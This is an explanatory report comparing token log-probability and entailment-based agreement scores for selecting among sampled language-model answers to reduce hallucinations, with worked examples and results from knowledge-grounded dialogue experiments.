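# Likelihood and entailment agreement as confidence scores for choosing among a language model's answers

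## Background: choosing one answer from several samples

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, usually a user's prompt. Its output sometimes includes plausible statements that are false or have no basis in the material the user supplied, which researchers call hallucinations. Because the model picks words partly at random, submitting the same prompt several times tends to produce different answers, some better than others. A simple remedy is to generate several answers, give each a confidence score, and keep the one that scores highest. One such score is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of the answer. Another measures how far the answer agrees in meaning with the other answers. Researchers disagree about which score better separates sound answers from hallucinated ones.

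### How one prompt yields different answers

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. After "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

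With the four probabilities above, two runs would pick the same first token only about a third of the time. The probabilities for each later token depend on the tokens before it, so an early difference can affect the rest of the answer. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the substance does too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

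A decoding method is the rule for turning probabilities into tokens, and it determines how much the samples vary. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" in the textbook example rises from 0.44 to 0.58, while "that" drops from 0.08 to 0.02. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so the size of the group changes from step to step. With p at 0.9, it would keep three of the four tokens in the example, but only one at a step where the top token had a probability of 0.95.

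Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random, and the result is the greedy answer. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step, as *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes, and returns the best finished one at the end. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) classes both methods as deterministic, so repeating a greedy run should reproduce the same answer. Getting a varied set of answers therefore requires some randomness.

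Lowering the temperature reduces randomness, which improves the quality of the samples but makes them less varied. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced nucleus sampling, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the start of a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search fell into a loop, repeating the name of a Mexican university, and sampling from the full set of probabilities produced gibberish. They traced the gibberish to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which sampling picks too often in total. Near-identical samples give a selection method nothing to choose between, while very loose sampling fills the batch with bad answers.

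### Unfaithful answers and false answers

An answer is faithful if the text given to the model supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the agency rejected the vaccine is unfaithful. The three wrong birthdays are factual errors because they don't match the real date, and the prompt contained no source text for them to contradict.

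An output can have one of these failings without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, examined a machine-written summary of an article about the race for London mayor. The summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article did not give the year, so the detail was true but unfaithful. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, construct a starker case, in which a model reads a document with the wrong location for the 2024 Summer Olympics. When asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers "Paris". A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in the article.

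Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Bang and colleagues want to keep the word for output that conflicts with the prompt or the model's training data. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, they would call the answer out of date but not a hallucination. Other researchers call any output a hallucination if it is false or the supplied source does not support it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, includes "factuality hallucination", meaning output that departs from known facts about the world.

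For comparing confidence scores, what each experiment checks matters more than the label. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of test. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked as hallucinations all passages that the supplied context contradicted or did not support, even true ones. In PreciseWikiQA, a second language model compared short answers with reference answers drawn from Wikipedia. A score could do well on RAGTruth by favouring answers that stay close to the supplied context, but this would not help on PreciseWikiQA, which supplies no context.

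### Entailment and entailment models

The usual way to tell whether two differently worded answers agree in meaning is to check for entailment. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof and allows for ordinary background knowledge.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the possible relations with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

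| Second sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "There are animals outdoors." | Entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors |
| "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | Neutral | It might be true, but the caption does not settle it |
| "The pets are sitting on a couch." | Contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once |

One statement can entail another without the reverse being true. A caption describing two dogs running outdoors entails that there are animals outdoors, but the presence of animals outdoors does not entail that two dogs are running. Similarly, a detailed answer can entail a vague one without the vague one entailing it. For practical purposes, two answers mean the same thing when each entails the other.

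An entailment model is a classifier that takes a pair of texts and assigns a probability to each of the three labels. It is trained on pairs that people have labelled. Bowman and colleagues built one of the large training collections by showing photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 online workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence per label, and the final collection had 570,152 pairs. Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of five people agreed on 98% of these, but all five agreed on only 58%. Some of the uncertainty in an entailment model's output therefore reflects disagreement among people about the correct label.

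Part of the difficulty is deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both refer to the same boat. Answers to one question mostly avoid this problem, since they are all about whatever the user asked. Length is a bigger concern, because the captions in the collection averaged 14 tokens and the sentences that workers wrote averaged about 8, so an answer several paragraphs long is very different from either.

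### Picking one answer, or flagging doubtful ones

In *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) sample N candidate answers to a single prompt, score each candidate, and return the one with the highest score. They try both scores compared in this report: the mean log-probability, which averages the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities, and the agreement score, which adds up the entailment probabilities between one candidate and the others. Their prompts include a passage of background knowledge, and they count a response as hallucinated if that passage does not support it.

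The software computes the scores using only the prompt, the candidates, the model's own probabilities and, for the agreement score, a separate entailment model. It runs no web search and has no reference answer. This keeps computation low and makes the method widely applicable, but the scores measure something like the model's confidence, which is only a proxy for whether an answer is true.

Within-question ranking means ordering the candidates for one prompt so as to pick one. Its accuracy can't exceed that of the oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct candidate whenever the batch contains one. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being correct, a random pick is right 30% of the time. With five candidates, the oracle is right whenever at least one is correct, which happens 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of the time, so a good score could improve accuracy a lot. If the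 model instead always answers 30% of the questions correctly and always gets the other 70% wrong, a random pick is still right 30% of the time, but so is the oracle, and no score can do better. How much ranking can help therefore depends heavily on whether right and wrong answers appear in the same batch. In the example of the three birthdays, none was correct, so even the oracle would have failed.

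Across-question detection, by contrast, orders answers to many different prompts so that a person or a program can flag the doubtful ones, perhaps to check or withhold them. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score places a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six pairs of correct and incorrect answers are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

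Agnimo and colleagues also report a measure that resembles the oracle comparison. They discard the answers with the lowest confidence scores step by step and track the average quality of those that remain. They then compare the improvement with what an ideal ordering would achieve by discarding the worst answers first. A result of 1 matches the ideal ordering, and 0 is no better than discarding at random.

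A score can flag doubtful questions well without helping to choose among the answers to any one question. For example, a score that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one would earn a high AUROC, but it could not rank the candidates for either question. Semantic entropy, a popular measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, has this limitation by design because it yields one number per question. Conversely, a score could order the answers to each question correctly but run higher for some questions than for others, in which case an AUROC computed over the pooled answers would understate how well it ranks them. Published AUROC figures therefore need some care when the aim is to pick an answer, and the two tasks give different results in practice.

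### The disagreement

Some researchers trust the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, because it applies to that exact answer and needs no second model to interpret it. Others trust agreement in meaning. They object that likelihood splits the probability of a single claim among its different wordings, such as "The FDA approved it in 2019" and "Approval came in 2019". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) make this objection in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and add that likelihood scores are sensitive to the length of the answer. But they also consider most current scores, including consistency checks, to be heuristics that carry no guarantee once the model, the prompt or the subject changes. A third group thinks neither signal is enough alone, and some of its members combine the two. They worry about errors that a model repeats. When Kalai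 and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten trials returned 2 or 3, so at least five of them agreed on the same wrong number.

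## How the two scores are computed and what each measures

An invented example helps to show both calculations. Suppose a user asks where Elvis Presley was born and supplies a passage stating that he was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and later moved to Memphis. The model returns five candidates:

1. "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi."
2. "He was born in Tupelo."
3. "He was born in Mississippi."
4. "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee."
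5. "He was born in Memphis."

The passage supports candidates 1 to 3 and contradicts 4 and 5. Their scores below are invented too, but models do give answers that contradict the passage. When Wan and colleagues gave a dialogue model a very similar passage, ordinary sampling produced "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee," while ranking by agreement returned "He was born in Mississippi."

### Mean log-probability

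The mean log-probability averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, the formula is:

mean log-probability = (1/T) · Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so a score closer to 0 means more predictable text. For example, in the phrase "So long and thanks for all the", "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.77. Their natural logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, which average −0.54.

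Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the mean log-probability. For "all the" it is about 1.7, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step. The candidate with the lowest perplexity always has the highest mean log-probability. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) uses "perplexity" for the negative mean log-probability itself, which gives the same ranking.

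The sum of the logarithms, before division by T, is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. An extra token can't raise this sum, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, but it can raise the mean. For example, "all" scores −0.82 by either measure, while "all the" has a lower sum (−1.08) and a higher mean (−0.54). The sum therefore tends to favour short answers, and dividing by length is meant to offset this.

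For the Presley candidates, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the figures are:

| Candidate | Supported by the passage | Tokens | Mean log-probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tupelo, Mississippi | Yes | 8 | −0.42 | −3.36 |
| 2. Tupelo | Yes | 6 | −0.70 | −4.20 |
| 3. Mississippi | Yes | 6 | −0.55 | −3.30 |
| 4. Memphis, Tennessee | No | 8 | −0.30 | −2.40 |
| 5. Memphis | No | 6 | −0.90 | −5.40 |

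Both versions give the highest score to candidate 4, which is false. Their rankings differ only in the order of candidates 1 and 3, because the longer answer has the better mean and the shorter one has the better sum. The choice between versions sometimes matters little in practice. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, used each version to pick one of several answers to each question in five question sets. With Qwen2.5-3B, both versions averaged 31.8% accuracy. With Llama3.2-3B, the sum averaged 53.6% and the mean 53.1%.

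Candidates 4 and 5 illustrate what the score measures. They name the same city, yet candidate 4 has the best mean of the five and candidate 5 has the worst. Their first five tokens, "He was born in Memphis", are identical, so the gap must come from what follows. Candidate 4 has a sum of −2.40, so the shared opening can't have a lower sum than that. The full stop in candidate 5 must then contribute −3.00 or less, a probability of at most 5%. After "born in Memphis", this model nearly always continues with the state. Candidate 5 scores badly because it stops early, which is unrelated to where Presley was born.

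The mean log-probability measures how predictable a particular wording is. Facts affect it, since the model assigns some probability to "Memphis" and some to "Tupelo" where the city appears. But the city is one token among six or eight, and the score averages its log-probability with those of tokens that mostly reflect grammar and phrasing.

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) describes three limits of scores like this one. First, a claim's probability is split among its different wordings, which Gillis and Trappenberg also object to. Second, the score depends on the model being well calibrated, so that its probabilities reflect how often it is right. Third, the score doesn't show how probability is spread among the alternatives. An answer with a probability of 30% would get the same score whether it had one alternative at 60% or seventy at 1% each.

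### The agreement score

Wan and colleagues define the agreement score for candidate i as:

AS(i) = Σ Entailment(i, j), summed over the candidates j

To compute entailment agreement, the software feeds the candidates to an entailment model two at a time. The model produces a raw score for each of its three labels, and the standard softmax formula converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then adds up the entailment probabilities for each candidate. The score's formula also includes each candidate's comparison with itself, but the figures here leave that out because it adds nearly the same amount to every total.

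An entailment model judges one direction at a time, so each pair of candidates yields two numbers. For the Presley batch, suppose they are as follows, where each figure is the probability that the candidate on the left entails the one at the top:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tupelo, Mississippi | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2. Tupelo | 0.62 | – | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
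| 3. Mississippi | 0.12 | 0.05 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4. Memphis, Tennessee | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | 0.98 |
| 5. Memphis | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | – |

Anyone born in Tupelo, Mississippi, was born in Mississippi, so candidate 1 almost certainly entails candidate 3. The reverse scores only 0.12 because Mississippi has many other towns. Entailment from "Tupelo" to "Mississippi" scores 0.75 because it requires knowing where Tupelo is.

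Wan and colleagues describe Entailment(i, j) as the probability that two texts "entail each other", but their definition does not say how to combine the two directions. A common solution is to average them, as Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) do in *Generating with Confidence*. For candidates 1 and 2, the average of 0.98 and 0.62 is 0.80. Candidate 1 also gets 0.55 with candidate 3 and 0.02 with each of the Memphis answers, for a total of 1.39. The totals for candidates 2 to 5 are 1.24, 0.99, 0.81 and 0.81, so the agreement score picks candidate 1, which is true and complete. The Memphis answers score lowest because each has strong agreement only with the other. Their log-probabilities do not affect the agreement score.

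Lin and colleagues divide each total by the number of samples, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. They prefer probabilities to a yes-or-no verdict because the meanings of two answers can partly overlap. For example, if the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor entirely different.

They also tried a more lenient measure, one minus the probability of contradiction, but entailment worked better in their tests on question answering. Irrelevant answers may not contradict each other. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of its ten answers were any good, but the contradiction measure indicated low uncertainty.

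### Agreement as minimum Bayes risk decoding

Statistical decision theory gives a reason to add up agreement in this way. Engineers used a rule for choosing outputs, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, in speech recognition and machine translation long before today's chatbots. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) quotes an early description of the result as a consensus translation, "closest on average to all likely translations". The agreement score follows from this rule in four steps.

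We choose a utility function u(h, r) that measures how good it would be to output the answer h if r were the ideal answer. If we knew r, we could pick the h with the highest utility.

**Average over what is unknown.** Since nobody knows r in advance, the rule weights each possible r by its probability and picks the answer with the highest expected utility:

best answer = the h that maximises Σ p(r) · u(h, r), summed over all possible answers r

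"Risk" is the same quantity expressed as an expected loss. Ideally, the probabilities would describe the answers that people would give, and *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) starts from those probabilities. They are also unknown, so the method uses the model's own probabilities instead. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) states the assumption that the model reliably approximates the human distribution. The substitution fails if the model strongly favours a false answer.

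**Replace the sum with samples.** No computer can go through every possible answer, so the software draws N samples from the model. A probable answer turns up more often than an improbable one, so a plain average over the samples approximates the weighted sum:

expected utility of h ≈ (1/N) · Σ u(h, sample j)

The same samples usually serve as the candidates, too.

If the utility u(h, r) is the entailment probability between h and r, the expression becomes the agreement score divided by N. Dividing by N does not change the ranking, so picking the answer with the highest agreement score is minimum Bayes risk decoding with entailment as the utility.

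The same rule leads to likelihood if the utility is changed to 1 for an answer that matches the ideal answer word for word and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of h is then p(h), the probability of that exact text, so the rule picks the most probable answer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) make this point in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, and Vashurin and colleagues derive it from the corresponding loss, where the risk of an answer is 1 − p(h). Likelihood therefore gives credit only for the exact wording, while agreement gives credit for any answer with a related meaning. Because the derivation leads to the probability of the whole answer, it justifies summing the logarithms but not dividing by length, which is a practical correction.

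Self-consistency, a popular method, lies between the two. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer several times, and the software returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility of 1 when two final answers match exactly and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

The derivation also shows that, with a perfect entailment model that returned only 0 or 1, the agreement score would measure the share of samples that entail a candidate. This share estimates the total probability that the language model gives to all answers implying that candidate, however they are worded. The estimate matters most when probability is thinly spread, because the most probable single text may then hold only a small share of the total. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that translation models spread probability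 over a large set of likely translations, often without one that is clearly the most probable.

The score is noisy because it uses only a few samples. Fadeeva and colleagues give the variance of the average as σ²/M for M samples, where σ² is the variance of a single comparison. Each comparison lies between 0 and 1, so σ² is at most 1/4, and the standard error for a fixed answer is at most 0.5/√M, which is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.25 with four. In the Presley example, candidate 1 averages 0.35 over its four comparisons and candidate 4 averages 0.20. Five new samples could easily include three Memphis answers and reverse the result.

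Short answers pose a further problem because many of the samples are identical. On 2,000 trivia questions, Fadeeva and colleagues found that 30–50% of samples repeated an earlier one when the answer was two to four tokens long, against about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more. The repeats show which answers are common, but generating them takes computing time. Fadeeva and colleagues instead use beam search to find distinct answers and weight each by its probability. With ten answers, this method is sure to have a lower error than the average for sampling if the ten together hold more than 84% of the total probability. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met this condition, but the method can have a lower error without meeting it, and it did better on average with all six models they tested.

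The decoding method also affects the estimate. Bertsch and colleagues explain that sampling from the model's full set of probabilities gives an unbiased estimate. A lower temperature or a cut-off such as top-k changes those probabilities, so the score then measures support under the changed probabilities. Bertsch and colleagues use this to explain why self-consistency worked best, among the sampling settings its inventors tried, with those closest to unrestricted sampling. Because unrestricted sampling also produces more gibberish, they suggest that it can help to use one set of samples as candidates and a separate, more representative set to judge them.

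### How the direction of entailment changes the winner

Minimum Bayes risk decoding inherits the biases of its utility. Bertsch and colleagues cite examples from machine translation, where one popular measure of word overlap leads to shorter sentences and a neural measure called COMET leads to more mistakes in names and numbers. Entailment has a bias of its own, which depends on the direction that the software counts. These are the totals for the Presley candidates:

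| Candidate | Average of both directions | How far the others entail it | How far it entails the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tupelo, Mississippi | **1.39** | 0.78 | **2.00** |
| 2. Tupelo | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| 3. Mississippi | 0.99 | **1.77** | 0.21 |
| 4. Memphis, Tennessee | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 5. Memphis | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.58 |

If the software scores a candidate only by how strongly the other answers entail it, candidate 3 wins. It is the vaguest of the true answers, and both Tupelo answers support it. Candidate 1 drops to fourth place, behind the false "He was born in Memphis", because few of the other answers are specific enough to entail it. This version fits the idea of counting the samples that back a claim, but it favors vague answers. If the batch had included "He was born in the United States", all five other candidates would have entailed it and it would have won easily.

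Counting only how far a candidate entails the others has the opposite effect, favoring answers with more detail. Candidate 1 scores highest here, but a candidate that added any detail to it would score higher. Suppose a sixth candidate read "He was born on a farm in Tupelo, Mississippi." It would score 0.98 for each of candidates 1 to 3 and 0.02 for each Memphis answer, for a total of 2.98, against 2.02 for candidate 1. Neither the passage nor any other sample mentions a farm, so this bias is the more dangerous one when the aim is to avoid hallucinations. Averaging the two directions would prevent the error in this case. If the other candidates each entailed the farm answer with a probability of 0.02, it would average 1.54, against 1.89 for candidate 1.

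The phrase "entail each other" could also mean that entailment must hold in both directions. One way to score this is to take the smaller of the two probabilities for each pair. The totals for the original five candidates would then be 0.78, 0.71, 0.21, 0.58 and 0.58. Candidate 1 still has the highest total, but candidate 3 has the lowest, below both false answers, because no other candidate means quite the same thing.

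In the real example from Wan and colleagues, the agreement score chose the vague answer "He was born in Mississippi." This kind of answer wins when the score measures how strongly the other answers entail each candidate. But the paper shows only the chosen answer and the one from ordinary sampling, and another version of the score could have made the same choice if the batch contained several similar answers.

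Fadeeva and colleagues instead use a formula that puts the sample first and the answer under evaluation second. Taken literally, with entailment as the measure, this formula scores how far the samples entail the answer, which favours vague answers. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) objects to treating entailment as symmetrical because this discards information about which answer implies which.

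*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) keeps that information by running the entailment model on every ordered pair and building graphs from the results. Answers that entail each other form one group, an arrow leads from a specific answer to any more general one it entails, and a separate link marks contradictions. For the Presley batch, with a cut-off of 0.5, candidates 1 and 2 would form a group with an arrow to candidate 3, and the two Memphis answers would form another group. The graph would show that "Mississippi" is a less precise version of "Tupelo" rather than a competing answer, which a single averaged number cannot show.

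All these versions rely on the entailment model, which can miss agreement. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) reports a similarity of only 0.015 between "These three became heroes" and a list of the three names.

### Cost and access

The mean log-probability takes almost no extra computation. The model already computes each token's probability when it generates the answer, so the software only has to save these values and average them. The score doesn't require a second model, but it does require access to the probabilities, which is easy when running an open model and may be impossible through a commercial service. Lin and colleagues designed their scores for services that return only text. When they tested GPT-3.5, they could not run the comparison methods that required internal probabilities.

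The agreement score uses only the text of the answers, but it requires an entailment model and many calls to it. Comparing each of N candidates with every other in both directions takes N × (N − 1) calls, which is 20 for five candidates, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. Lin and colleagues point out that the entailment model can be much smaller than the language model, since judging whether one text follows from another is simpler and does not require the same knowledge. Reusing results for identical answers would also save many calls when the answers are short.

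Bertsch and colleagues describe a way to reduce computation further, which is to narrow down a large set of candidates with a fast measure and apply the slower one only to those that remain. Nguyen and colleagues avoid pairwise comparisons by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaging the lists, and picking the answer closest to the average. For N answers, this requires N conversions instead of about N² comparisons. However, the distance between two lists is the same in both directions, so the method can't distinguish a vague answer from a specific one that implies it.

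How much computation the agreement score adds also depends on the task. To pick one answer from several, the software has to generate all the candidates whichever score it uses. To flag a single doubtful answer, it can compute the mean log-probability from that answer alone, but it needs extra samples to compute the agreement score. Vashurin and colleagues reduce this extra computation by training a small network to predict a similar consistency score from the language model's internal state. The network needs no correct answers for training and no extra samples once trained, but it requires access to the model's internal state, whereas the agreement score can be computed from text alone.

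Only the agreement score depends on the other samples in the batch. Candidate 4's agreement score would rise if two more samples named Memphis, but its mean log-probability would still be −0.30. At a temperature of 0, every sample is normally the same greedy answer, so all of them agree and the agreement score is useless as a measure of confidence. The mean log-probability still differs from one prompt to the next.

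## The direct comparison, in dialogue based on a supplied text

Wan and colleagues compared the two rankings using the same prompts, number of candidates and judge. They published the study in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It is now dated, since its models have between 117 million and 3 billion parameters and are far smaller than those in use today. Other researchers have since tested within-question ranking on newer models.

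### Design

The task was knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which a model receives a short text and part of a conversation and must reply using what the text says. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four models on examples of the task: GPT2-small, GPT2-medium, T5-base and OpenLlama-3B.

The examples came from FaithDial, a collection of about 5,600 conversations. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) built it from an older collection called Wizard of Wikipedia, where one person uses a Wikipedia snippet to inform another. They found hallucinations in 71.4% of the older replies and paid workers to rewrite them. In one conversation, a user who is scared of sharks asks "Do you surf?" The original reply is from someone who loves surfing. The rewritten one says that a bot can't surf and uses the snippet to describe what a surfer does. After rewriting, 94.4% of a sample of 500 replies were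 faithful.

Wan and colleagues tested their models on FaithDial's test conversations and on two datasets the models had not been trained on, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. CMU-DoG contains conversations about films, and TopicalChat covers a wider range of subjects. Their supplied texts average 215 and 271 words, respectively, compared with 27 for Wizard of Wikipedia.

They used three decoding methods: top-k sampling with k at 50, nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 and the same top-k limit, and beam search with five beams. For each prompt they generated five candidates and ranked them by each score. The agreement probabilities came from an off-the-shelf entailment model based on RoBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification. A second RoBERTa-large classifier, FaithCritic, then labeled whether the supplied text supported the chosen reply, with no human check.

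### Correlations with hallucination

Before testing either ranking, Wan and colleagues measured how closely each score tracked hallucination. They drew five nucleus samples for each FaithDial test prompt and correlated the scores with FaithCritic's assessments. A negative correlation means more confident replies tended to contain fewer hallucinations. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the score accounts for.

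| Model | Likelihood: correlation | Variance | Agreement: correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small (117M parameters) | −0.265 | 7.0% | −0.165 | 2.7% |
| GPT2-medium (345M) | −0.231 | 5.3% | −0.146 | 2.1% |
| T5-base (220M) | −0.205 | 4.2% | −0.067 | 0.4% |
| OpenLlama-3B (3B) | −0.173 | 3.0% | −0.110 | 1.2% |

Likelihood has the stronger correlation for all four models, but even its best result leaves 93% of the variance unexplained. The p-values make the relationship look much stronger. In a related test of whether faithful replies had higher likelihood than hallucinated ones, the p-value for GPT2-small was about 10⁻²⁰⁹.

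A p-value indicates how surprising the data would be if there were no relationship, and with enough data even a very weak relationship has a tiny p-value. FaithDial's test set has 7,101 turns, about half of them the bot's, so five candidates for each bot reply make roughly 17,500 candidates. At that sample size, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.008, so T5-base's correlation of −0.067 is almost nine standard errors from zero. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because five replies to the same prompt are not independent observations.

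The share of variance, however, makes the scores look worse than they are. FaithCritic classified only 8.8% of GPT2-small's nucleus samples as hallucinated, and a correlation with such a rare outcome stays low even when a score separates the two groups fairly well. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated replies follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of −0.265 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, and −0.165 to about 0.66. Both are better than guessing, but neither is reliable enough for judging a single reply.

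A more serious limitation is that these correlations pool the replies to thousands of prompts, so they are evidence about detection across questions. They could come entirely from the difference between easy prompts, where the snippet answers the user directly, and hard ones, which tend to lead the model to talk about itself. Testing whether a score can select a good reply requires using it to choose among several replies to the same prompt.

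### What each ranking picked

These are the percentages of GPT2-small's replies on FaithDial that FaithCritic classed as faithful, with five candidates per prompt:

| Decoding method | No ranking | Ranked by likelihood | Ranked by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 91.2 | **97.6** | 95.7 |
| Top-k sampling | 83.4 | **95.6** | 89.9 |
| Beam search | 66.0 | **73.9** | 71.6 |

Ranking by likelihood removed nearly three quarters of the hallucinations with either nucleus or top-k sampling. Ranking by agreement removed about half with nucleus sampling and about two fifths with top-k. Since every choice was between candidates for a single prompt, differences between easy and hard prompts can't explain these gains. The results also set a lower bound for the oracle, because at least 97.6% of the nucleus batches must have contained a reply that FaithCritic would accept. Right and wrong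 replies therefore often appeared in the same batch, which gave ranking many chances to improve the choice.

The full comparison covers four models, three collections and two sampling methods, and likelihood beat agreement in 23 of the 24 combinations. The gap was often widest on CMU-DoG, where nucleus sampling with GPT2-small gave 38.3% faithful replies without ranking, 50.0% when ranked by likelihood and 40.8% when ranked by agreement.

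The task may have made agreement a less effective confidence score. When a user asks where Presley was born, faithful answers should largely entail one another, but conversational replies can use the same snippet in different ways. One candidate might talk about a band's albums and another about its sales, and neither would entail the other even though the snippet supports both. Many replies also contain greetings, follow-up questions or remarks about being a bot, which contain few claims for an entailment model to compare. Agreement could do better on questions with one right answer, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

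The results were different with beam search. Agreement did better in seven of the 12 combinations of model and collection, likelihood did better in four, and one was a tie. Beam search looks for probable text, so its final candidates probably differ less in likelihood than independent samples do, which would make likelihood less useful for ranking them. Any gain from ranking by likelihood may come largely from dividing by length.

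However, the beam-search results also deserve less weight because most of them conflict with findings from newer models. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared decoding methods on 37 such models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found that greedy decoding and beam search generally produced fewer hallucinations than sampling. T5-base fits that finding, with 99.3% faithful replies on FaithDial from beam search and 87.7% from nucleus sampling. For the other three models that Wan and colleagues tested, the rate was 22 to 27 percentage points lower with beam search than with nucleus sampling. Wan and colleagues wrote their own version of beam search, which may have worked poorly with those three models.

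### More candidates, and cases where ranking did harm

Wan and colleagues repeated the GPT2-small test on FaithDial with 10 and 20 candidates. With beam search, agreement rose from 71.6% in the original test to 76.6% with 10 candidates and 78.1% with 20, overtaking likelihood, which fell from 73.9% to 73.7% and then 72.9%. One would expect this because extra samples make the agreement score less noisy but don't change each reply's mean log-probability.

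They conclude that agreement gains from more candidates and that likelihood gains little. Their sampling results don't really bear this out. From 5 to 20 candidates, these were the changes in the share of replies that FaithCritic flagged as hallucinated:

| Decoding method | Likelihood, 5 candidates | Likelihood, 20 | Agreement, 5 candidates | Agreement, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
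| Top-k sampling | 4.4% | 2.7% | 10.1% | 5.5% |

With nucleus sampling, both ranking methods removed nearly half of their remaining hallucinations. With top-k sampling, ranking by agreement again removed nearly half, and ranking by likelihood removed about two fifths. Agreement improved by more percentage points largely because it had more errors left to remove. With nucleus sampling, it needed 20 candidates to do about as well as likelihood had done with five.

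Ranking sometimes lowered the share of faithful replies. With OpenLlama-3B, beam search and CMU-DoG, the share was 44.1% without ranking, 41.9% with likelihood and 40.6% with agreement. With T5-base, nucleus sampling and TopicalChat, likelihood lowered it from 26.4% to 23.8%, while agreement raised it to 27.9%, the only sampling result in which agreement beat likelihood. Across all 36 combinations, likelihood did worse than no ranking in six and agreement did worse in three. All of these cases used beam search except the T5-base one. Some of the losses are only a fraction of a percentage point and may be noise.

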